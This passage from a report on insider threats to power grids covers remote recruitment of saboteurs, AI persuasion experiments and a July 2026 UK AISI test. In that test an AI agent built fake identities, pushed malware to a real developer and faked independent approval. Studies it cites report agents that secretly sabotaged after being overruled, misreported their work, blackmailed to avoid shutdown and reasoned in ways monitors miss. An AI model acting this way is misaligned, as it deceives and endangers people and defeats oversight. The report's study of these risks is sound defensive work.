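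A November 2026 study from Michigan Technological University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn offers a way to think about these obstacles. It models attacks on power transmission as a series of moves between system states, each with its own probability. The journal's publisher, KeAi Publishing, reports the main finding in its summary, *How insider threats reshape cybersecurity risks in power grids*. Insiders, and outsiders with an insider's help, can reach the most serious states in fewer steps, and each step is more likely to succeed.

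Some invented numbers illustrate how AI might change the comparison between outsiders and insiders. Suppose an outsider must complete five steps with a 50 percent chance at each, while an insider needs only two steps with an 80 percent chance at each. The outsider succeeds 3 percent of the time and the insider 64 percent. If AI raises the outsider's chance to 90 percent at every step, the outsider succeeds 59 percent of the time and has little reason to involve an employee. But suppose one of the five steps is crossing into an isolated network, and even with AI the outsider has only a 5 percent chance of doing that remotely. With the other four steps still at 90 percent, the outsider's overall chance falls back to about 3 percent. Deceiving a technician into making the connection might raise the chance of crossing to 30 percent, and the chance of the whole attack succeeding to about 20 percent.

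Without AI, the same deception would have raised the overall chance only from 0.3 percent to about 2 percent. In this example, better hacking makes the technician more valuable to the attacker because fewer attacks fail at the other steps. The objection therefore suggests that attackers need employees less in general, but it strengthens the case for protecting the few employees who can do what software can't.

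The researchers also simulated several safeguards. Dividing the network into zones and checking every request to cross between them reduced the modeled exposure to computer compromise by 69 percent, but improved the overall score, which weighed several kinds of risk, by only 7.6 percent. Giving privileged users dedicated, locked-down workstations reduced the exposure from links between computers and physical equipment by 46 percent. No single measure did well against every major risk, and the best choice depended on the assumed mix of outsiders, insiders and attacks through suppliers. The percentages come from a model and may not carry over to a real grid, but they suggest that a utility that plans only for outsiders could choose the wrong safeguards.

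Attackers can also combine the two methods. The Wolf Creek hackers first broke into a construction company, then used its email system to make their messages believable. An intruder inside the utility's own network could be even more convincing by learning who approves what and writing from a real colleague's account. Employees who check only that they recognize the sender would be easy to fool, and one false work order might deceive both people whose agreement a procedure requires. Confirming an unusual request by phone or in person still helps if the second channel does not depend on the compromised network. However, attackers may also target the phones, as they did when they jammed the call center in Ukraine.

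Automatic protection can stop an attack that nobody has noticed. In 2017 a Russian programmer allegedly installed software on the safety system of a foreign refinery to let the plant run dangerously while appearing normal. The software instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. An employee who worked with that equipment every day might have foreseen the fault, so even an attacker who can reach the controls remotely may want such knowledge.

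If AI keeps making direct intrusion easier, attackers will have less reason to deceive office staff and more reason to approach technicians, maintenance contractors and control-room operators.

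## Recruiting strangers online: Russian sabotage agents and Chinese job advertisements

Before the Koeberg bombing, Rodney Wilkinson's handler met him outside South Africa about once a month. Russian intelligence now hires people through messaging apps to commit arson, without meeting them. Western governments say Chinese intelligence similarly uses job advertisements to reach people with sensitive information, which China denies. These campaigns are the closest human precedents for recruitment by an AI system, because the recruit often deals only with an online account and may never learn who is behind it.

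### Who works for Russia

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, people acting for Russian intelligence have set fires, mailed explosives, painted graffiti and photographed infrastructure across Europe. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research foundation, and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, had jointly counted 151 of these incidents by February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France (ICCT, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, 2026).

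The count mixes grave attacks with trivial ones. In November 2025 saboteurs blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. The same month, French police arrested a man filmed sticking pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe. The count also includes failed plots. The authorities had foiled 21 of the first 110 incidents, according to *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025). The true total is probably higher, because ICCT and GLOBSEC leave out incidents they cannot confidently attribute to Russia. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone but rarely found out who was responsible.

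ICCT and GLOBSEC have identified 172 perpetrators. About 95 percent were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Roughly half lived outside the country they attacked, traveling there for the job and leaving immediately afterwards. Forty-four had a criminal record, and 11 were under 18. The largest group was people from former Soviet states who had settled elsewhere in Europe, many of them Ukrainians who had fled the war. Most of this group were in their thirties to fifties, and they were often unemployed, in debt or doing blue-collar work.

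Bart Schuurman, a researcher at Leiden University, built a separate dataset of 145 people, whom he calls low-level agents. In *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) finds that they were mostly men, typically in their mid-thirties, with Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians overrepresented. These findings are close to those of ICCT and GLOBSEC, but the two datasets probably include many of the same people, so the agreement adds only a little confidence.

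Researchers disagree about whether these agents are "disposable". *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* draws on a workshop that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, held in Warsaw in November 2025 with police, academics and journalists. It describes a gig economy in which recruiters hire people online for a day's work and give them no protection. But Schuurman found that more than a third of the agents took part in several operations and more than a quarter worked in several countries. The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that Russian services hope low-level agents will progress, as some did in Soviet times.

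Both descriptions can be true if recruiters invest little in each recruit at first and keep those who prove useful. ICCT and GLOBSEC found that recruits often began with simple tasks for very small sums. The tasks and the pay then grew together, and in some cases recruits went on to major arson or explosives attacks. For a plant, this gradual escalation is more worrying than one-day hiring. An employee who would refuse to damage equipment might agree to take a photograph, and would then have something to hide when the recruiter asked for more.

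### Pay, and knowing who is paying

Money was by far the most important motive. Even most of the 26 people whom ICCT and GLOBSEC classed as clearly pro-Kremlin were willing to take payment. The offers RUSI collected ranged from a few dollars for spraying graffiti to $400 for putting up a camera and as much as $10,000 for a killing. One workshop participant said recruiters often offered Ukrainians about a tenth of what they paid people in Western Europe. Recruiters also broke promises. The 18-year-old whom a Lithuanian court convicted of setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used car instead of the €10,000 he expected.

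The Russian campaign shows that remote recruiters can find people who will commit serious crimes for little money. A plant operator has a secure job, with a salary and pension worth far more than a few hundred euros, and it's unclear what sum, if any, would tempt someone with that much to lose. Small sums have tempted insiders before, as they did Leonid Smirnov, but his wages had collapsed.

It is hard to say how many recruits did not know whom they were working for. The clearest figure comes from the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report, which covered 131 perpetrators. Daly writes in *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, an article for the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, that more than half "knew exactly who they were working for". So at most 65 did not know, and these may include some whose knowledge the researchers could not establish. In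 the later update, all but one of the pro-Kremlin recruits knew they were acting for Russian intelligence, but the young recruits often had no idea who the real client was.

After riots in Britain in 2024, Russian-backed Telegram channels posed as right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Anyone who accepted would have known what they were doing but not who was paying them, which makes them closer to a recruited insider than a deceived one. RUSI also mentions Ukrainians who were closer to deceived insiders because they did not understand the true nature of their tasks. An AI recruiter would not need to prove who it was working for, since people have already committed arson without knowing who they were working for.

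Some of this recruitment was between people who already knew each other. Vlasenko writes that it took place mainly online, particularly on Telegram, but also through friends and family. Some handlers found recruits in prison. ICCT and GLOBSEC found that first contact from someone known before the war was particularly common among refugees from territory that Russia now occupies. An AI system could not draw on a shared past unless it impersonated someone the recruit knew.

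OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes how reporters from several European outlets invented Valeri Ivanov, a part-time land surveyor in Estonia who wanted extra money, and answered an advertisement in his name on a pro-Russian Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers. The recruiter asked for proof of identity, military experience and any criminal past. After a short exchange, the recruiter offered $10,000 for destroying military equipment. When Ivanov asked for a specific address, the recruiter told him to suggest a target himself.

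Nobody has linked that account to an attack, but officials at four security agencies told the reporters that the conversation closely resembled real cases. Indrek Kannik, who runs an Estonian security think tank, called the method "trash fishing" because few people take the bait and it costs little to try. In OCCRP's report of the conversation, the recruiter never asked where Ivanov worked. He seems to have wanted somebody willing to light a fire rather than somebody with access to anything.

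### Attacks from outside the fence

ICCT and GLOBSEC do not describe any of the 172 perpetrators as working at the site they attacked, and Schuurman highlights no such case either. Outsiders could reach most of the targets, such as shops, warehouses, vehicles, monuments and railway lines. A group in Latvia prepared to burn a truck inside a critical infrastructure facility, but the published account doesn't include the type of facility or how the group expected to get in.

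Insiders could be missing from the data partly because their sabotage is harder to recognize than a stranger setting fire to a warehouse. If a technician damages a pump, the utility may blame poor maintenance. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the recruiters advertised to anyone, and a person who crosses a border for a day's work cannot also be a trusted employee at the target.

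Many of these recruits would never have reached a plant's sensitive areas. A criminal record check would have flagged about a quarter of them, and the teenagers and day-trippers would not have applied. The settled workers with debts are a more realistic concern, because such people do work for utilities and their contractors, and debt alone rarely disqualifies someone from ordinary maintenance work. An outsider might also try to get hired under a false identity, but that is more a vetting problem than a recruitment one.

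The Russian cases support the claim that strangers can hire saboteurs from a distance. The worry about AI recruiters also depends on strangers being able to hire people who are already trusted, which needs different evidence.

### Job advertisements for people with access

On June 3, 2026, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint bulletin about fake recruiters. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* calls it the group's first of its kind. The agencies accuse China's military intelligence services of using job sites to find people with access to classified or privileged information. Intelligence officers or their associates allegedly pose as recruiters or consultants for companies outside China.

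The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the American copy of the bulletin, sets out the approach in five stages:

1. First contact: the recruiters advertise for foreign policy or defense analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank the résumés they receive by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive information.
2. Interview: if there is one, it takes place by video or phone. The recruiters hide their identity and may ask about government contacts or, for military personnel, about their role and unit.
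3. Initial testing: the applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as international trade or defense in the Indo-Pacific region.
4. Further requests and a change of platform: the recruiters say the client needs more privileged information for the next reports. At some point they usually move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.
5. Payment: each report earns from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, with more on offer for more sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of somebody the recruit has never met.

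The tasks escalate here as they do in the Russian campaign, but they start more innocently, since writing a paid report from public information is normal work for an analyst. There may be no single moment when the recruit decides to betray anybody, because each report reveals only a little more than the last.

The Record reports that recruiters used to message their targets directly on LinkedIn but now increasingly post advertisements, thousands of them, and wait for applications. This blurs the distinction between volunteers and recruits in older studies of insiders, because a person who answers such an advertisement has started the contact but has not volunteered for espionage. Recruiters also no longer have to search for people who want extra work, because those people identify themselves by applying.

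The bulletin does not mention power or water companies. It lists people with security clearances, military personnel, and those with indirect access to government information, such as academics and journalists, as likely targets. But the broader phrase "anyone with access to classified or privileged information" would cover some nuclear plant employees, and there is no obvious reason the method would not work on an engineer looking for consulting income. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, warned in guidance quoted by The Record that the information recruiters want may be neither classified nor an obvious target for spies. A utility's maintenance schedule might fit that description.

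The Canadian edition, the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, adds that intelligence services also try to recruit the friends and relatives of people in sensitive jobs. It notes that recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, so that the recruit can plausibly deny having known. This suggests that some recruits may suspect the truth but prefer not to ask.

Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) recently received approaches of this type after publishing an investigation of China. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a "William Harrison" of a Singapore firm who offered $300 per article, plus bonuses. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a Chinese name. A second supposed consultant, "Gregory Thompson", sent a link to a document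 and asked for comments on it. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal information. If the link was malicious, the job offer was also a phishing attempt, and opening the document could have exposed secrets that the reporter would never have sold. Utility staff could face the same combination of recruitment and phishing.

China rejects the accusations. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson told The Record that the alleged threat was "entirely fabricated" and called the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence network. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, found it "ironic" that an alliance that spies on the world should blame China, according to Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China points to irony behind Five Eyes' spy allegations* (2026). Spying by the Five Eyes would not make their claim about China false, but the bulletin gives outsiders little way to check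 it. The agencies say they have identified people who took part, some of whom faced prosecution or lost their jobs or security clearances. They do not name these people or say how many people applied, wrote a report or went on to hand over secrets. The five governments' agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they routinely share intelligence and may be relying on the same sources.

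If the agencies are right about the Chinese campaign, remote recruiters can reach people in trusted positions and get some of them to sell information, but that campaign involves no sabotage. Neither the Chinese nor the Russian campaign includes a publicly known case of a trusted employee damaging their own workplace for someone they had met only online.

### What AI has done so far, and what people expect of it

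Some direct evidence shows AI being used in approaches like these. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a small set of accounts, probably from China, had used ChatGPT to write English-language emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails invited them to paid consultations and, according to CyberScoop, purportedly came from a Hong Kong company called Nimbus Hub Consulting. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) adds that the same accounts asked for guidance on face-swapping software, which could help a recruiter get through a video interview. The emails look much like the approach in the Five Eyes bulletin, though this doesn't prove that the same organization was behind both.

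An earlier case provides weaker evidence. In June 2025 OpenAI described a group that had used its models to translate messages from Chinese and write what looked like marketing material. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the group claimed in this material to conduct "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources". OpenAI thought the claims were consistent with the group's online activity. But the group had an incentive to exaggerate if it was advertising its services, and OpenAI saw it use AI only to write, translate and analyze data.

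The Five Eyes bulletin does not mention AI, but Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China’s spy recruiting efforts* presents it as a sign of concern that China is using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers. China may be doing so, and AI would make it easy to produce thousands of advertisements. OCCRP concluded that a person wrote most of the messages from "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"), the Telegram account that Valeri Ivanov communicated with, and that only the menus at the start were automatic.

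The expectation is still reasonable. The five stages in the bulletin consist almost entirely of reading résumés, writing messages, talking by video and commissioning reports, all of which current AI systems can do. Human recruiters have to choose between sending the same advertisement to thousands of people and giving a few people their full attention, but with AI they could do both.

AI would also make some official warning signs less useful. The Canadian government tells people to look out for spelling mistakes, generic job descriptions and profile pictures that appear elsewhere online. A language model makes few spelling mistakes and can tailor a job description to one reader, and an image generator can produce a face that nobody has used before. Other signs on the list should stay useful for longer, such as payment from an account with no clear connection to the company, or a promise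 of more money for non-public information. A recruiter who wants that information eventually has to ask for it, however well the messages are written.

### The arithmetic of approaches and reports

A recruiter who approaches more people is more likely to find someone willing to help, but the employer is also more likely to hear about it. In a hypothetical case where a recruiter approaches 500 employees, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

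Now suppose 5 percent of employees would report such an approach. The employer would receive about 25 reports on average, and the chance that all 500 employees stay silent is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 billion. Even if only 0.5 percent would report it, the chance of complete silence is about 8 percent. A few employees can therefore warn their employer of a mass campaign even if almost everyone else ignores the messages.

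A warning is most useful before anyone has been recruited. If the recruiter in this example contacts people one at a time, the chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports is about 2 percent at the higher reporting rate and 16 percent at the lower. If the recruiter contacted everyone on the same morning, nobody could be warned before being approached. But the recruitment the Five Eyes describe takes several stages, so a prompt warning could still reach an employee who had gone no further than writing the trial report.

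Someone also has to combine the reports from different utilities. If the same 500 people work for 50 utilities, with ten at each, then at the 5 percent reporting rate each utility has a 60 percent chance of receiving no reports. About 30 of the 50 would not know that anyone was approaching their staff, even though the industry as a whole had received about 25 reports. North American electricity companies already have an information-sharing center that could pass on such warnings. The recruiter is probably abroad and may lose only an account, so a report mainly protects the next employee.

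Careful targeting weakens this protection. Suppose the recruiter studies the workforce first and approaches only ten people who are in debt or bitter about a missed promotion, of whom 1 in 20 would agree. The chance of finding at least one recruit is about 40 percent, about the same as in the mass campaign. But with 5 percent reporting, the chance that nobody reports rises from almost zero to 60 percent. Reporting would have to become much more common to make up for that. At 39 percent, the upper limit that MITRE gave for the reporting of insider threat incidents, the chance that none of the ten reports falls below 1 percent.

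The calculation also assumes that people recognize the recruitment attempt, and that each person's chance of missing it is independent of everyone else's. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold with a good cover story, because everyone hears the same one. If there is a 20 percent chance that a fake consultancy is convincing enough to fool the entire staff, the chance that nobody reports the approach is at least 20 percent, however many people the recruiter contacts. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that can defeat the two-person rule. AI could make it more likely by improving the cover story.

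Employees who do become suspicious may keep quiet. They may not want the boss to know they answered an advertisement for another job. Someone who has already written two paid reports has more to fear, and the Five Eyes bulletin lists prosecution and dismissal among the possible consequences just before it asks people to come forward. The agencies are right to warn applicants about the law, but a utility that wants early reports could also promise not to punish employees who come forward before handing over anything sensitive. RUSI suggests going further and paying people who report recruitment attempts.

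A utility could also require staff in sensitive jobs to tell the security office before accepting any paid consulting, whoever the client appears to be. An honest engineer fooled by a fake company would then report the offer even without suspecting it, and someone with more experience could check whether the company exists. The rule would not stop an employee who had already decided to sell information secretly.

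## An AI agent that tried to deceive a real person: the UK test of July 2026

In the phishing and recruitment campaigns described so far, people chose whom to deceive and why. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AISI, an AI agent began deceiving strangers although nobody had asked it to. It tried to get a programmer to approve harmful code but failed.

### The task and the test conditions

The test was a hacking exercise in which each agent worked alone, over many steps, to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing an existing network with a new one, and ran seven models a total of 122 times.

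AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive to see the most the models could do. The agents could use the open internet, as a human attacker could, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The public cannot get the models in that configuration. AISI also mistakenly gave some agents on the harder network the instructions for the easier one. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos 5, said this put the intended route off limits and made the task very difficult, if not impossible, within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The mistake only partly explains the agents' behavior, because some agents with the right instructions also went beyond the exercise.

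Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the incident gives little idea of how often an agent would try to deceive someone.

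### Invented colleagues

That agent, running Mythos 5, had failed to get into the network by permitted means. It found a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and wrongly connected the project with the exercise. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent researched the project's maintainers, opened an account under an invented identity and submitted a change containing harmful code.

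Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting, the agent then edited the code to look harmless, wrote that the earlier version contained leftovers from private testing, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. A second invented account then posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong.

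The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced part of AISI's technical report, including a summary of the agent's reasoning (Willison, 2026). According to the summary, the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would not look coordinated. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

The agent also emailed two developers under invented names, attached harmful files to some of the emails, and considered returning under a new identity. The effort lasted about a day and a half. Human fraudsters have used all these methods for years. AISI considers the case new because the agent used deception to pursue its task without being instructed to deceive anyone.

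### What stopped the agent

Demir did not realize he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts contradicted him. He then ran the code on an isolated system and used Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed he had been right. The isolation was important because, according to AISI's technical report, the agent briefly had access to the system on which a suspicious user, presumably Demir, was testing its code. The maintainer then refused the change for security reasons.

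AISI discovered the activity separately on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

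AISI found no real-world harm but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Demir had no formal part in approving the change and could comment only because the project was public. A deceptive request to a control room would probably arrive privately, so an outsider like Demir could not see it. The two-person rule would add a second approver, but the agent tried to fake that kind of independent approval, so the rule helps only if staff confirm who the second person is.

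### Whether the agent treated the people as real

The agent had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the case would be weaker evidence that AI agents are willing to deceive real people. AISI's evidence on this was mixed in August, so its researchers ran experiments to find out more.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the agent submitted the harmful code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue on a simulated internet. It continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it directly,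 Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, even with only about four additions.

Asking an AI agent whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, possibly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

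An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The security expert Bruce Schneier read AISI's instructions to the agents and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. AISI acknowledges that it never told the agents to avoid social engineering. The sharp drop suggests that Schneier is largely right about this incident, and that a company using AI agents should forbid them to deceive people. However, a loophole cannot explain the three runs in which Mythos 5 ignored a clear instruction.

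Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for claiming that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. In about a third it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but did not have the training data to check. An agent dealing with a power plant might find equally poor excuses, since plants hold drills and train operators on simulators.

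Such reasoning can also mislead whoever monitors the agent. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. An AI developer may have a record of every message the agent sent and still not be alerted to a problem. AISI is sharing the transcripts of its own incident with METR, an organization that investigates AI incidents, for independent review.

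### How often other models do it

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them several times each. They measured how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped in the other runs.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
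|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might go further where deceiving someone was easier. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of runs and delivered harmful code in 8 percent. These rates might have been higher if it had not run out of room to continue so often.

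Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work, because they were far more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their behavior. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more often than it would have on the real internet, because it concluded in 89 percent of runs that the simulator was making up its results.

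The rates also depend on the test. Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered harmful code in AISI's simulations. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of the model's simulated runs, down from about 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model. The two tests probably counted different things, and neither result estimates how often the model would deceive people in ordinary use.

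### Deception and blackmail in simulated offices

An agent at a utility is more likely to do office or engineering work than to take part in hacking exercises. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for harmful behavior in simulated jobs closer to that kind of work. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and its manager had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the one run described in detail, the model reported that everything had gone normally and admitted the truth only when the manager asked whether the run had used the approved settings. One other model secretly interfered in 1 of its 20 runs, and the remaining ten models never did in a combined 200 runs.

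The researchers had adjusted the scenario to bring out such failures, and Gemini suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, so the rate is weak evidence of how often they would occur in everyday use. Even so, when the manager asked a specific question, the agent gave information that its report had left out. A plant supervisor could ask the same kind of question about an AI agent's work.

This research followed a 2025 study of coercion. In that study's best-known scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in these tests, although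 newer models might also recognize such a famous scenario.

A blackmailer needs damaging information, and an agent with access to a utility's email might come across some while doing its normal work. That would be a reason to limit what the agent can read, even if it behaved well in tests.

An agent may not need a secret to pressure someone. Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an AI agent's proposed change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This is weaker evidence of what agents do unprompted than AISI's incident, because an agent's owner can influence its behavior through instructions. But it happened outside a test, and the agent again targeted someone with the authority to approve something.

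The four new case studies also include AI agents that coached people to disclose confidential information. This is closer to recruitment than anything in AISI's incident, because the people would know they were disclosing it. But it happened only in simulations, so it does not show that an agent could persuade a real employee.

### From a code maintainer to a plant operator

Like a control-room operator, the GitHub maintainer had the authority to approve a change that the agent could not make itself, and the agent tried to get that approval by deception. This is good evidence that an AI agent can start social engineering without instructions, and it makes the idea of an agent posing as a company engineer more believable than it was before July 2026.

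There is much less evidence that such an attempt would work at a plant. The agent failed against people who routinely consider proposals from strangers, whereas control room operators have little reason to act on a stranger's message. The agent also communicated only in writing, and a plant's procedures may require a work order, a phone call or a visit to the equipment. But Demir had time to test the code, while an operator dealing with a supposedly urgent fault might feel less free to wait.

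The test conditions make the incident more relevant to a criminal attack than to an ordinary AI assistant at a utility, which would usually have its safety filters on and no order to break into anything. AISI gave its agents the sort of goal a criminal would, and one of them tried to deceive a person without being told to. An attacker who told an agent only to get into a utility's network might therefore end up deceiving the utility's employees without having planned to. AISI stopped its agent when it began contacting strangers, but an attacker would have no reason to do so.

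The incident provides almost no evidence about long-term recruitment. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent offered anyone money or tried to befriend anyone, and its effort lasted less than two days. The ANC's work with Rodney Wilkinson at Koeberg took months, and an AI agent would have to keep up a false identity for as long with an employee who could report it at any time.

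## Can AI talk people into costly acts? The persuasion experiments

The agent in the July 2026 test could not persuade a programmer to accept its code, but AI systems have done much better in controlled experiments. They have changed people's opinions, raised money and got university staff to click on links, sometimes more effectively than skilled humans. No one in these experiments was asked to risk losing their job or going to prison, so it is unclear how far the results apply to plant staff.

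### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments (with plans published in advance), in which AI and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell these people whether their partner was a human or an AI.

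In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and the top performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

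| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but they were not clearly more persuasive.

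The humans matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limit, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and whether the claims were true mattered little. Participants were also very poor at telling which partners had made things up.

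If the AI's advantage comes from volume, it should shrink when messages are short. A control room that handles requests by phone, with set wording, would give an AI little room to make 37 claims. A recruiter who exchanges a few lines a day with an employee would also gain little from speed. But an AI that only matches a coached champion debater is still very persuasive.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

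### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, after a conversation with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, three times the canvassers' effect. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead over the canvassers, between 11 and 18 pence, is more certain. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision.

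In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an overlapping team, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The debaters' results may therefore be a poor guide to whether an AI could get an employee to do something.

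In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signatures mainly among people who already did. Past insider cases fit this pattern, since people such as Rodney Wilkinson at Koeberg were inclined to act before anyone recruited them. An AI may be better at getting a resentful employee to act than at turning a contented one against the plant.

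One task in these experiments required some effort: participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organization behind the petition. The AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one of the eight petitions. Boring clicks are a crude stand-in for weeks of secret work, but the result gives no reason to think that people who readily sign a petition will also put in effort.

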